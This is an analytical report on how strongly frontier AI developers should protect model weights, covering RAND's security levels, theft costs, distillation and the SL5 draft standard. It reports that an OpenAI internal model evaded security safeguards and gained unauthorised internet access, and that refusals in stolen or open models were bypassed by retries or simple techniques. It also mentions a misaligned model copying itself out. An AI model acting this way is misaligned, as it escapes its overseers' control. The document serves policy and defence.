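# The unequal costs of too much and too little security for frontier AI model weights

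## Choosing a security level before a model's abilities are known

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned to do. Training software starts the weights at random values, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day, has weights that fill terabytes of storage. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers without giving customers the weights.

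A developer can guard its model weights too lightly or too heavily. If security is too light, a thief may copy the weights, and nobody can recall a copied file. Too much security slows research, frustrates staff and costs money, perhaps to protect a model that a thief could do little harm with. The developer also has to choose a security level early, before it knows what the model will be able to do.

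### Why a copy is enough

The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) focuses on weights because stealing them gives a thief the result of all the spending on training. Training a frontier model takes data, unpublished methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A skilled team might infer the architecture, which determines how the weights combine, from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At half a cent, a million dollars buys 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Models and prices have changed since 2024, but training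 a frontier model still costs far more than running a copy.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this when someone runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

Some features of weights make them easier to protect. Weights can take up terabytes, so transferring them takes time and is easier to detect than an engineer leaving with a memorized architecture. Most staff who work with a model don't need to read the raw file, so a developer can give them interfaces for using the weights without copying them. But a commercial model has to stay online for customers, which limits how much its owner can isolate it.

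### Why the choice comes first

A model's weights exist from the first day of training, and the training software saves copies at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A thief can take any of these copies. To find out whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, the developer has to test it, and the most informative tests need a model that is finished or close to it. Until then, the developer has to rely on forecasts. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they use more computing power for training, but predicting which abilities will come with the lower error is much harder.

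Anthropic's recent models show how unevenly capabilities can advance from one model to the next. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased system, "Model 2", that surpassed the company's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview, which could identify severe software vulnerabilities automatically. A developer that planned its security around a typical advance might well have been unprepared for Mythos Preview, though it would have had little trouble with Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation in its chapter on misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), which is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

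A developer also cannot wait until release to choose a security level. Anthropic's researchers were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work while the public had no access to it. Its weights were therefore already in daily use and connected to other systems.

In November 2026 Anthropic made a security decision of this kind before it had begun training the model, when there were no weights yet to protect. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment, roughly how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that it would grow if progress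 by January was unsatisfactory. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

RAND suggests that developers might in future match security measures to the assessed risk of each model, and apply such measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. The default is then the level of security in place while a model's abilities are still unknown. This period may last months and includes all of training.

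### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of which security level a developer should choose by default uses RAND's scale. To build it, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted hacking operations into five categories by resources and skill, with each category having all the capacities of the ones below it. They then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in. For each method and category of attacker, they collected a score from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company.

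The security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow from those scores. Each level is the protection a system needs against the matching category of attacker. A defence against an attack method first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method, though RAND also adjusted the results in repeated rounds with its experts.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
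| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or go after whichever target is easiest |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading hacking organisations, chiefly those of states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with teams that tailor their research to a single target |

SL5 requires only that a system could plausibly stop the kind of operation that even the most advanced states rarely mount. The money and secrecy behind these operations make them very hard to defend against.

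Going beyond SL3 is a large step because a developer has to build defences against kinds of attack that it could previously ignore. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker categories of attacker but probably feasible for one or both of the stronger two.

A company choosing SL4 or SL5 also has less expert agreement to guide it. RAND found that experts agreed much more about what the three weaker categories of attacker can do than about what the top two can do. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital intrusion, but widely on physical access, supply chains and the recruitment of insiders. They were particularly divided over the feasibility of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from such things as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and over access "at scale" to zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the wider security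 community do not yet know about. RAND derives each level's requirements largely from these judgements, so the disagreement also affects the requirements for SL4 and SL5. A company could spend heavily on an SL5 programme and still leave open a route that some experts had warned of, or it could pay for a defence against something that no attacker can do.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report independently and got no immediate reply from either company, according to its account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Neither company fully meets SL3, according to Brianna Rosen, who once served on the National Security Council at the White House and has examined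 how both protect their systems. She was speaking to the Financial Times.

Anthropic disputes this picture. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reports the company's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact score, because an outside assessor cannot see the controls or weaknesses that a company keeps confidential, and the difference between SL3 and just below it could easily disappear on closer inspection.

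It does much less to answer the charge that states could break in. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August risk report treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers armed with novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at the AI companies, also puts them broadly at SL3. It is still disputed whether the two companies are at SL3 or slightly below it, but none of these accounts puts either of them at SL4.

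RAND designed the upper levels against attackers who are already active. The same Reuters article cites a New York Times report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI-driven tool to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either, and China has historically denied allegations of cyberespionage. If the report is right, the kind of adversary that SL3 leaves out has breached networks whose owners have every reason to guard them closely.

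Moving to a higher security level would change how the companies work. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Rosen thinks it would require measures such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. Mehta notes that such measures could slow development.

### Under-securing and over-securing

Suppose, for simplicity, that a developer can choose either a lower security level, about where the leading companies are now, or a higher one meant to stop states. Suppose also that the model will turn out to be either ordinary, meaning its theft would do limited harm, or dangerous, meaning its theft would do very great harm. A dangerous model might, for instance, give whoever obtains it a powerful means of attacking computer networks or designing pathogens. The developer must choose the security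 level (the rows of the table below) before learning which kind of model it has (the columns).

| | The model turns out to be ordinary | The model turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer chose the lower level** | The level fits. Work goes quickly, and a theft would do limited harm. | **Under-securing.** A capable attacker who tries in time may get a dangerous model and keep it. |
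| **The developer chose the higher level** | **Over-securing.** The developer gives up speed and money for protection that the model did not require. | The level fits. The developer bears the same costs and gets the protection it needed. |

Both errors are matters of degree, since a model that requires SL5 is less adequately protected at SL3 than at SL4. Both are also judged in hindsight, by comparing the chosen level with the abilities the model turned out to have. If a developer chooses the higher level and the model turns out not to need it, that alone does not show that the choice was bad, because the developer may have weighed the evidence sensibly.

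An ordinary model still needs some protection, because its owner paid to train it and has a commercial reason to keep rivals from taking it. But the public may welcome the spread of such a model. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls openly released models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs users nothing beyond the computing power to run it. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies has no value. Over-securing a model therefore means protecting it above the security level its abilities call for, which is low for some models.

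The argument for a high default security level, called here the asymmetry claim, is that theft is permanent while excess security can be reversed, so a developer that does not yet know what its model can do should guard it as though it were dangerous. If a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model, the thief will still have the copy after the developer raises its security. In 2024, RAND pointed to at least one leading model that had already leaked irreversibly. If the developer instead over-secures an ordinary model, it can relax the controls once tests show that the model is ordinary, which ends the burden they impose.

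Much of this claim is open to question. A stolen model cannot be recovered, but the harm may be modest if anyone can match the model a year later. It is also doubtful that a developer can fully recover from too much security, because relaxing the controls does not give back the months spent under them. Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continue through the winter's postponement, to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

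The two errors also differ in how certain they are to do harm. A developer that chooses the higher level starts paying for it immediately, however dangerous the model turns out to be. Too little security leads to disaster only if the model is dangerous and a capable thief tries to steal it while the protection is still too weak. How likely that is depends on facts about attackers that RAND's own experts could not agree on.

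## What a theft of weights costs and why it cannot be undone

Someone who steals model weights copies them to machines the developer does not control, and the damage comes from that copy. The original file stays on the developer's servers, so customers see no difference and the developer may not notice the theft.

### What changes once a copy is out

The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show how well those safeguards work, because their users have the same access to the weights as a thief would.

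Stolen weights retain the effects of refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. But whoever holds the weights can train the model further, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that refusals are often easy to reverse. The institute's testers rarely needed further training to get past them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers retried a few times until it complied.

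The thief can also pass the copy on. Police might seize a server, and a court might order a company to delete the file, but nobody can confirm that no other copies exist. RAND gives two examples of such leaks: a model from Meta and, arguably, one from the French company Mistral.

### Misuse, a rival's gain and lost investment

The losses from a theft fall on different people. The thief, or someone who gets the copy from the thief, can misuse the model, for example to break into hospital networks or work on a pathogen. Most victims of such misuse have no connection to the developer.

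A company or government that steals a rival's weights mainly gains time. It immediately gets what might have taken it months to build, and it gains more if the stolen model can help build the next one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. It says that each American model generation Chinese developers distil lets them lock in gains just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. Stolen weights would give them the model itself instead of an imitation. Anthropic's engineers relied on Model 2 before any customer could use it, so a rival that stole it then would have acquired an engineering tool that was not for sale.

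A government that believes it is in a race would count a rival's gain from the theft as a loss, but customers might welcome a second supplier.

The developer's financial loss is easier to bound than the harm from misuse, which has no comparable limit. The developer has already spent the training money and still has the model after a theft, but it loses exclusivity and therefore some of the income the model would have earned before a better one replaced it. That income is a rough upper limit on the developer's loss.

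The developer bears the commercial loss but only part of the harm from misuse, so a company that considered only its own finances would protect a dangerous model too little. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never hears of a hack, users and national security could be harmed while the company suffers no direct financial or reputational damage.

### How the loss depends on the thief

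What a thief wants from the weights affects how many people end up with them. The table compares three cases.

| Thief | Misuse | A rival's gain | Lost investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that guards its copy | One government uses the model against targets it chooses | Large, if the state shares the model with its own AI developers | Small while the copy stays secret |
| A criminal group that sells copies | Every buyer can misuse the model or resell it | Depends on whether a buyer builds AI models | Grows as copies spread, though many businesses would avoid a stolen model |
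| An insider who publishes the file | Anyone with enough computing power can misuse the model | Every competitor can study it | Probably the largest of the three |

A state that steals a model has a reason to limit the number of copies, because its advantage depends on others not having the model. It also has skilled hackers who can make good use of it. The likely harms are espionage, sabotage and a faster national AI programme. These are serious, but the government directing them can be deterred and has its own population to protect.

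A criminal group that steals weights makes money by selling them, and it cannot stop its customers from reselling them. As the number of holders grows, so does the chance that one of them wants to do something almost no government would attempt, such as releasing a pathogen. But the developer is more likely to notice weights on sale than weights in an intelligence agency's data centre, and a warning gives defenders some chance to prepare. Weights stolen by a state can also spread further, since an insider or another state can steal its copy.

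### How fast a stolen model loses its value

Nobody can take back the Meta model that leaked in 2023, but few people would go to much trouble to get it now. Meta later published Llama 3.1 405B, which trailed the best proprietary model by only 71 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A stolen copy keeps working indefinitely, but its holder's advantage over everyone else shrinks as freely downloadable models improve.

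Raschka measures that difference by counting, for each major open-weight release, the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general ability, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

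Open-weight models seem to lag further behind proprietary ones in hacking ability, which matters more for misuse. AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the proprietary frontier.

The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found a lag of about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The private tests and the hacking tests are better for judging a theft,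 and they suggest a lead of perhaps six to ten months over free alternatives, compared with three or four based on general scores alone.

Even these figures probably understate the thief's lead. They are measured from a proprietary model's public release, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals weights during training or internal use gets those extra months too.

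The earlier a model is stolen, the more the thief gains. Suppose a model starts six months ahead of anything freely available and its advantage shrinks evenly to nothing over those six months. A thief who takes it on the first day gets the equivalent of three months at full advantage. A thief who takes it after four months starts with a third of the original advantage and has two months left to use it, so he gets the equivalent of a third of a month, or one ninth as much. Real advantages don't shrink so evenly, because some abilities appear in rival models all at once, but the early weeks still deserve the strongest protection.

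### How many chips a thief needs

The thief also needs hardware. Brundage takes a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as a conservative example of frontier size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill two terabytes. If each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs ten chips working together just to hold the model, and far more to run thousands of copies or serve millions of customers.

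This favours thieves with data centres, though even a large state could run short of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Chinese developer that stole an American model might be unable to offer it as widely as its owner does.

A single attack needs much less hardware. At Anthropic's advertised prices, AISI paid roughly $85 for each long run in which Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 tried to take over a simulated corporate network. A thief without a data centre would pay more per run. A shortage of chips limits how many attacks a thief can mount at once, but it does little to prevent the first one. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that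 models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less, although these were new models and not the old weights.

### What distillation already gives away

A rival can get part of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

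On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory and said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used pools of accounts and resellers that hid where the requests came from. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

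In their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies presented less evidence about the Chinese government's role. SecureWorld notes that they inferred the government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not document any state direction.

If the agencies are right, a rival can get many of a model's general abilities by training on its outputs. Stealing the weights then adds less than the cost of training would suggest, but it still adds something. The White House science office said in an April memo, reported by Defense One (2026), that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Brundage similarly argued in 2025 that an attacker would sometimes still want the actual weights, for instance where the base model matters.

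Tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, give some idea of what distillation leaves out. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data extracted from Claude Fable 5 to train it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how the British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking ability in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked for exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

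The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, roughly as a thief would. Customers, including distillers, get the versions with safeguards on. A model that declines to write exploits gives a distiller none to learn from, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse, though the assessment did not test this explanation.

Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. An outsider cannot question a model that its developer keeps for internal use, so theft may be the only way to get its abilities early. A developer can interrupt distillation by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how many questions they ask or, as the agencies recommend, quietly giving them worse answers, but it cannot do any of this to someone running stolen weights.

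### Harm that outlasts the model's lead

The strongest reason to treat theft as irreversible is that a thief can do something lasting with a stolen model even if it is only briefly ahead of other models. A pathogen designed with the model remains dangerous after better models appear, and an intruder who used it to enter a network may still be there a year later. Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. The personal histories in those files remained valuable to a foreign intelligence service after the hackers' tools went out of date.

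Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a lead of a few months can matter. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its release to selected organisations that defend important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. Someone who stole the weights that April could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed.

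The lead lasted only until August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues judge to have strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an experiment at Epoch AI supports their judgement of the model's abilities. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each.

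Much of this harm was arguably coming anyway. If free models acquire the same abilities five months later, good security only delays the attacks by five months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Software makers can repair thousands of flaws in five months, so an attack that would have worked earlier may fail by then. Vaccines and stockpiles against a new pathogen usually take longer to prepare, so the same delay might prevent a smaller share of the harm, even though the total harm would be far greater.

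### Which models would cost most to lose

Criminals would now gain little by stealing Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, for hacking, because they could download the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 did, at an estimated $46 a run compared with about $85. AISI tested only hacking, so Opus 4.5 might still be worth stealing for other uses, but free models have since improved in general ability too.

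Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to the opposite case. No free model could do what it did, and defenders had urgent work to finish before one could. Even a thief who kept the copy for private use could have done lasting damage, and one who sold it would have let criminals nobody was watching for do the same.

An unreleased model may have a longer lead than a released one, and outsiders cannot copy its abilities through distillation. If it turns out to be dangerous, this makes it the most attractive target for theft. It may also turn out to be a modest improvement that open-weight models match within months. The developer cannot reliably tell which while the model is still in training, but a thief can copy the weights then and find out later.

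## What strong weight security costs a developer

A developer that wants to keep states from stealing its model weights has to impose controls on everyone who trains, tests or uses the model, from the first day of training. Most of the burden is the time these people lose. Brundage argues that security burdens AI companies mainly by slowing them down, and much less through spending on staff and equipment.

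In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, published a draft of what SL5 would require. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips, so a complete programme would involve more. It doesn't estimate the price or how much the measures would slow research, but its requirements are specific enough to work out where the delays would come from.

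### A network with no outside connection

Under the draft, a company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no link to the internet or any other outside system. The machines on that network that handle weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", smaller sealed-off areas that must each fit inside a single facility.

The largest commercial cost may be that the company can't sell access to such a model in the usual way, because nothing the public can reach is allowed on the network. Ten months before the draft, Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) listed as an open question whether a model at SL5 could keep answering queries at all. The draft is written mainly for a company close to automating its own research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. A company that still depends on subscriptions would have to give up that income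 or keep a second, less protected copy for customers, which thieves would then target.

Staff also lose access to the web. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) recommends finding out beforehand which sites employees use and arranging substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which is a partial step towards isolation.

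Strong security also delays training data. Attackers can plant text on the web that teaches a model harmful behaviour, so under the draft all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People then review some or all of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the company would wait longer and pay reviewers without getting dependable protection.

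### Signed code and a cap on outgoing data

Machines in a weight enclave run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so that the chip can check it first. The draft bans interactive coding there, but machine learning researchers usually work that way, changing a line, running the program and using the result to decide what to change next. If testing and signing took a day, someone who would have tried ten variations in an afternoon would need two working weeks. The draft lets researchers run unreviewed code outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, where experiments can query the model but cannot read or change its weights.

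Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected intruder can't send the weights out quickly. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the rate, but as a rough estimate, a cap of about 63 kilobytes per second would make stealing a two-terabyte model take a year. At four characters per token, that is roughly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. A company that wanted thousands of copies doing research would soon reach the limit. It could then move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, or send out only the model's final answers, without its intermediate reasoning.

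The cap is a bigger problem when a developer spreads a training run over several data centres. The sites have to keep exchanging gradients, which list the adjustment to make to each weight. A full gradient is about as large as the weights, so if the cap makes stealing the weights take a year, a single exchange without compression takes about a year too. The draft therefore has the company carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training over several sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. Their one workaround, which they call speculative, is to exchange gradients by drive once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model learns by trial and error.

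A company that could not make this work would have to do the whole training run at one site, and might end up with a smaller model than its rivals. The rule could still change, since the Task Force has asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links can be safe enough to replace the drives.

### Vetting, escorts and compartments

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they face restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the top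 level, so these operations have to wait when the required approvers are asleep or on leave.

The draft treats every room with access to the network as a secure area. It forbids wireless devices, cameras and video calls there, and allows windows only if safety codes require them. Two people with top-level vetting must be present at all times, and anyone without that vetting needs an escort who has it. Taken literally, this means an ordinary researcher would need an escort all day to use a terminal. The company would have to put a large share of its researchers through top-level vetting or pay people to escort them.

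Brundage considers government clearances unworkable as a general requirement because so many essential staff at American AI companies are not citizens. Thiergart adds that the clearance process is too slow for the industry, and that engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The 2026 draft addresses these objections by relying on private vetting and allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. But it leaves open whether private vetting is good enough against a nation-state attacker, and it lists privacy law in California and Illinois as a possible obstacle to monitoring staff.

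Limiting each team to the information it needs reduces what a single spy can take. But it also means fewer people can spot a mistake, and two teams may unknowingly work on the same problem. Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

OpenAI has tried a milder form called "information tenting". According to The Decoder, employees could discuss the o1 model during its development only with colleagues who had access to the project. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) quotes an employee who called the arrangement "very tight" and complained that "you either had everything or nothing". Some insiders also worried that the wider security drive would alienate staff of Asian descent. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid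 fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its tightening after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times reporting, and none compares OpenAI's output before and after the change. OpenAI finished o1 under these rules, so they were workable, but it might have finished sooner without them.

### Buildings, chips and "tens of billions"

The draft calls for shielded rooms to stop spies from reading data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. It also calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the most sensitive weights, which weaken the emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Builders need to plan for the shielding from the start.

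The developer also needs chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor and can deny the host computer access. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips don't meet these requirements. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's central processor, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attack. Chip makers have to add such features at the design stage, years before delivery, so a developer has to press for them, and perhaps pay for them, long before it knows whether any of its models will need them. After delivery, it has to test samples, look for signs of tampering and keep checking its suppliers and their suppliers.

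The best-known price estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's scale. It says that full-scale SL5 facilities, which the US government would own, would require "tens of billions" in funding. The proposal doesn't show how it reached this figure or say how large the facilities would be. It also doesn't separate the extra cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings any large data centre needs, so security might be only a small part of the total. For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

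Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train them. These would cost less and could house a model found to be dangerous after training, but they would not protect its weights during training.

### How much slower the work would go

There appears to be no published measurement of how much controls like these slow AI research. A figure of 50 per cent is in circulation, but it is a hypothetical from Brundage, who writes that a company could not accept a security measure that slowed it by "say, 50%". He adds that most measures have a much smaller effect, although introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

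How much security actually slows development matters a great deal to a company in a race. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same pace. If security halves the developer's pace, the developer loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up in six months. If security slows the developer by 10 per cent, the rival needs two and a half years to catch up. Few companies would accept the first slowdown if their rivals didn't, but many could live with the second. If every company adopted the same controls, none would fall behind the others, which is partly why Nevo wants the government involved.

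Anthropic has postponed its next model, but the delay is hard to interpret. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a developer three months ahead. But Amodei does not say how much of that time is for security and how much is for alignment. The delay also gives Anthropic time to build better controls, so it is weak evidence of how much slower people will work once those controls are in place.

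Strong security also takes staff away from other work. Fortune reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. If each engineer cost the company $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $150 million a year, far less than Nevo's estimate. The products they would otherwise have built could well be worth more than the $150 million.

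Weak security can also cause delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Stricter isolation might have prevented this, so a fair estimate of the burden of security controls would subtract the delays they avoid.

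### Why safety research may suffer more

Researchers trying to make models more capable can test many of their ideas on small models that need little protection. They then plan a large training run in advance, which leaves time to test and sign its code. Safety researchers more often need the newest model itself, since a smaller one may behave differently in tests of whether a model deceives its testers or whether a weaker model can supervise it. Their work is also harder to plan, because one strange answer can lead to a new set of experiments.

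Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, would probably suffer most. It needs direct access to the weights, so the draft confines it to the enclaves, where researchers can't code interactively and the cap limits how much data they can take out. The suggestion to keep the model's intermediate reasoning in the enclaves would also force safety teams to do their monitoring there, because they read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something its developers would not want.

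Strong weight security also makes outside scrutiny harder. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Under the draft, the company would have to vet or escort each evaluator.

The difference may be smaller, because training takes place in the enclaves too, so capability researchers would also face the restrictions. Much safety testing consists of asking a model questions and reading its answers, which the draft allows elsewhere on the network. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that defences against state hackers overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out. The difference would depend heavily on how a company allocated scarce bandwidth, approvals and escorts. Safety researchers would wait longest if it gave priority to the work that earned the most money.

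### Guarding only the weights

Brundage thinks companies can avoid many of these costs by concentrating on the weights instead of trying to protect everything. Almost all uses of a model, even by researchers, need no direct access to its weights, so the company could keep them in a heavily guarded data centre and allow only certain kinds of data in or out. Brundage compares this to the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on but hardly anyone needs to handle. A company could also decide how strict to be for each model.

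Protecting only the weights would be cheaper, largely because ideas are much harder to contain. An engineer can pass on a new training method in a sentence or two, so keeping it secret means controlling whom the engineer talks to. A company that protected only its weights could drop most of the compartments, let most researchers work at ordinary desks and go on selling access to the model. The Task Force's draft covers much more, including research secrets, software and the model's inputs and outputs. According to the draft, even the building requirements depend on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of ideas.

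Selling access does weaken one of the main defences, a cap on outgoing data. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything the company needs to send out. A company that sold a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in the earlier example. An intruder could hide the weights in that traffic within days, so the company would have to check the data's content as well as its volume. Brundage proposes approving particular kinds of queries and responses and reviewing anything else.

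He also wrote in 2025 that the chip features needed for this were not yet usable with production-size models, and the gaps listed in the 2026 draft suggest the problem remains. A rival could still learn a company's methods and use them to train its own model. Brundage accepts that risk because the rival would need a lot of computing power to benefit.

The savings would also be uneven. Product teams would hardly notice the controls, but people who write training code or study the model's internals would still work under most of them. For this group, *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends trying out a secure way of accessing weights while the old way is still available. Engineers who find that it causes "too much friction" can then go back to the old way while the security team improves the new one.

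## Which costs of excess security can be recovered

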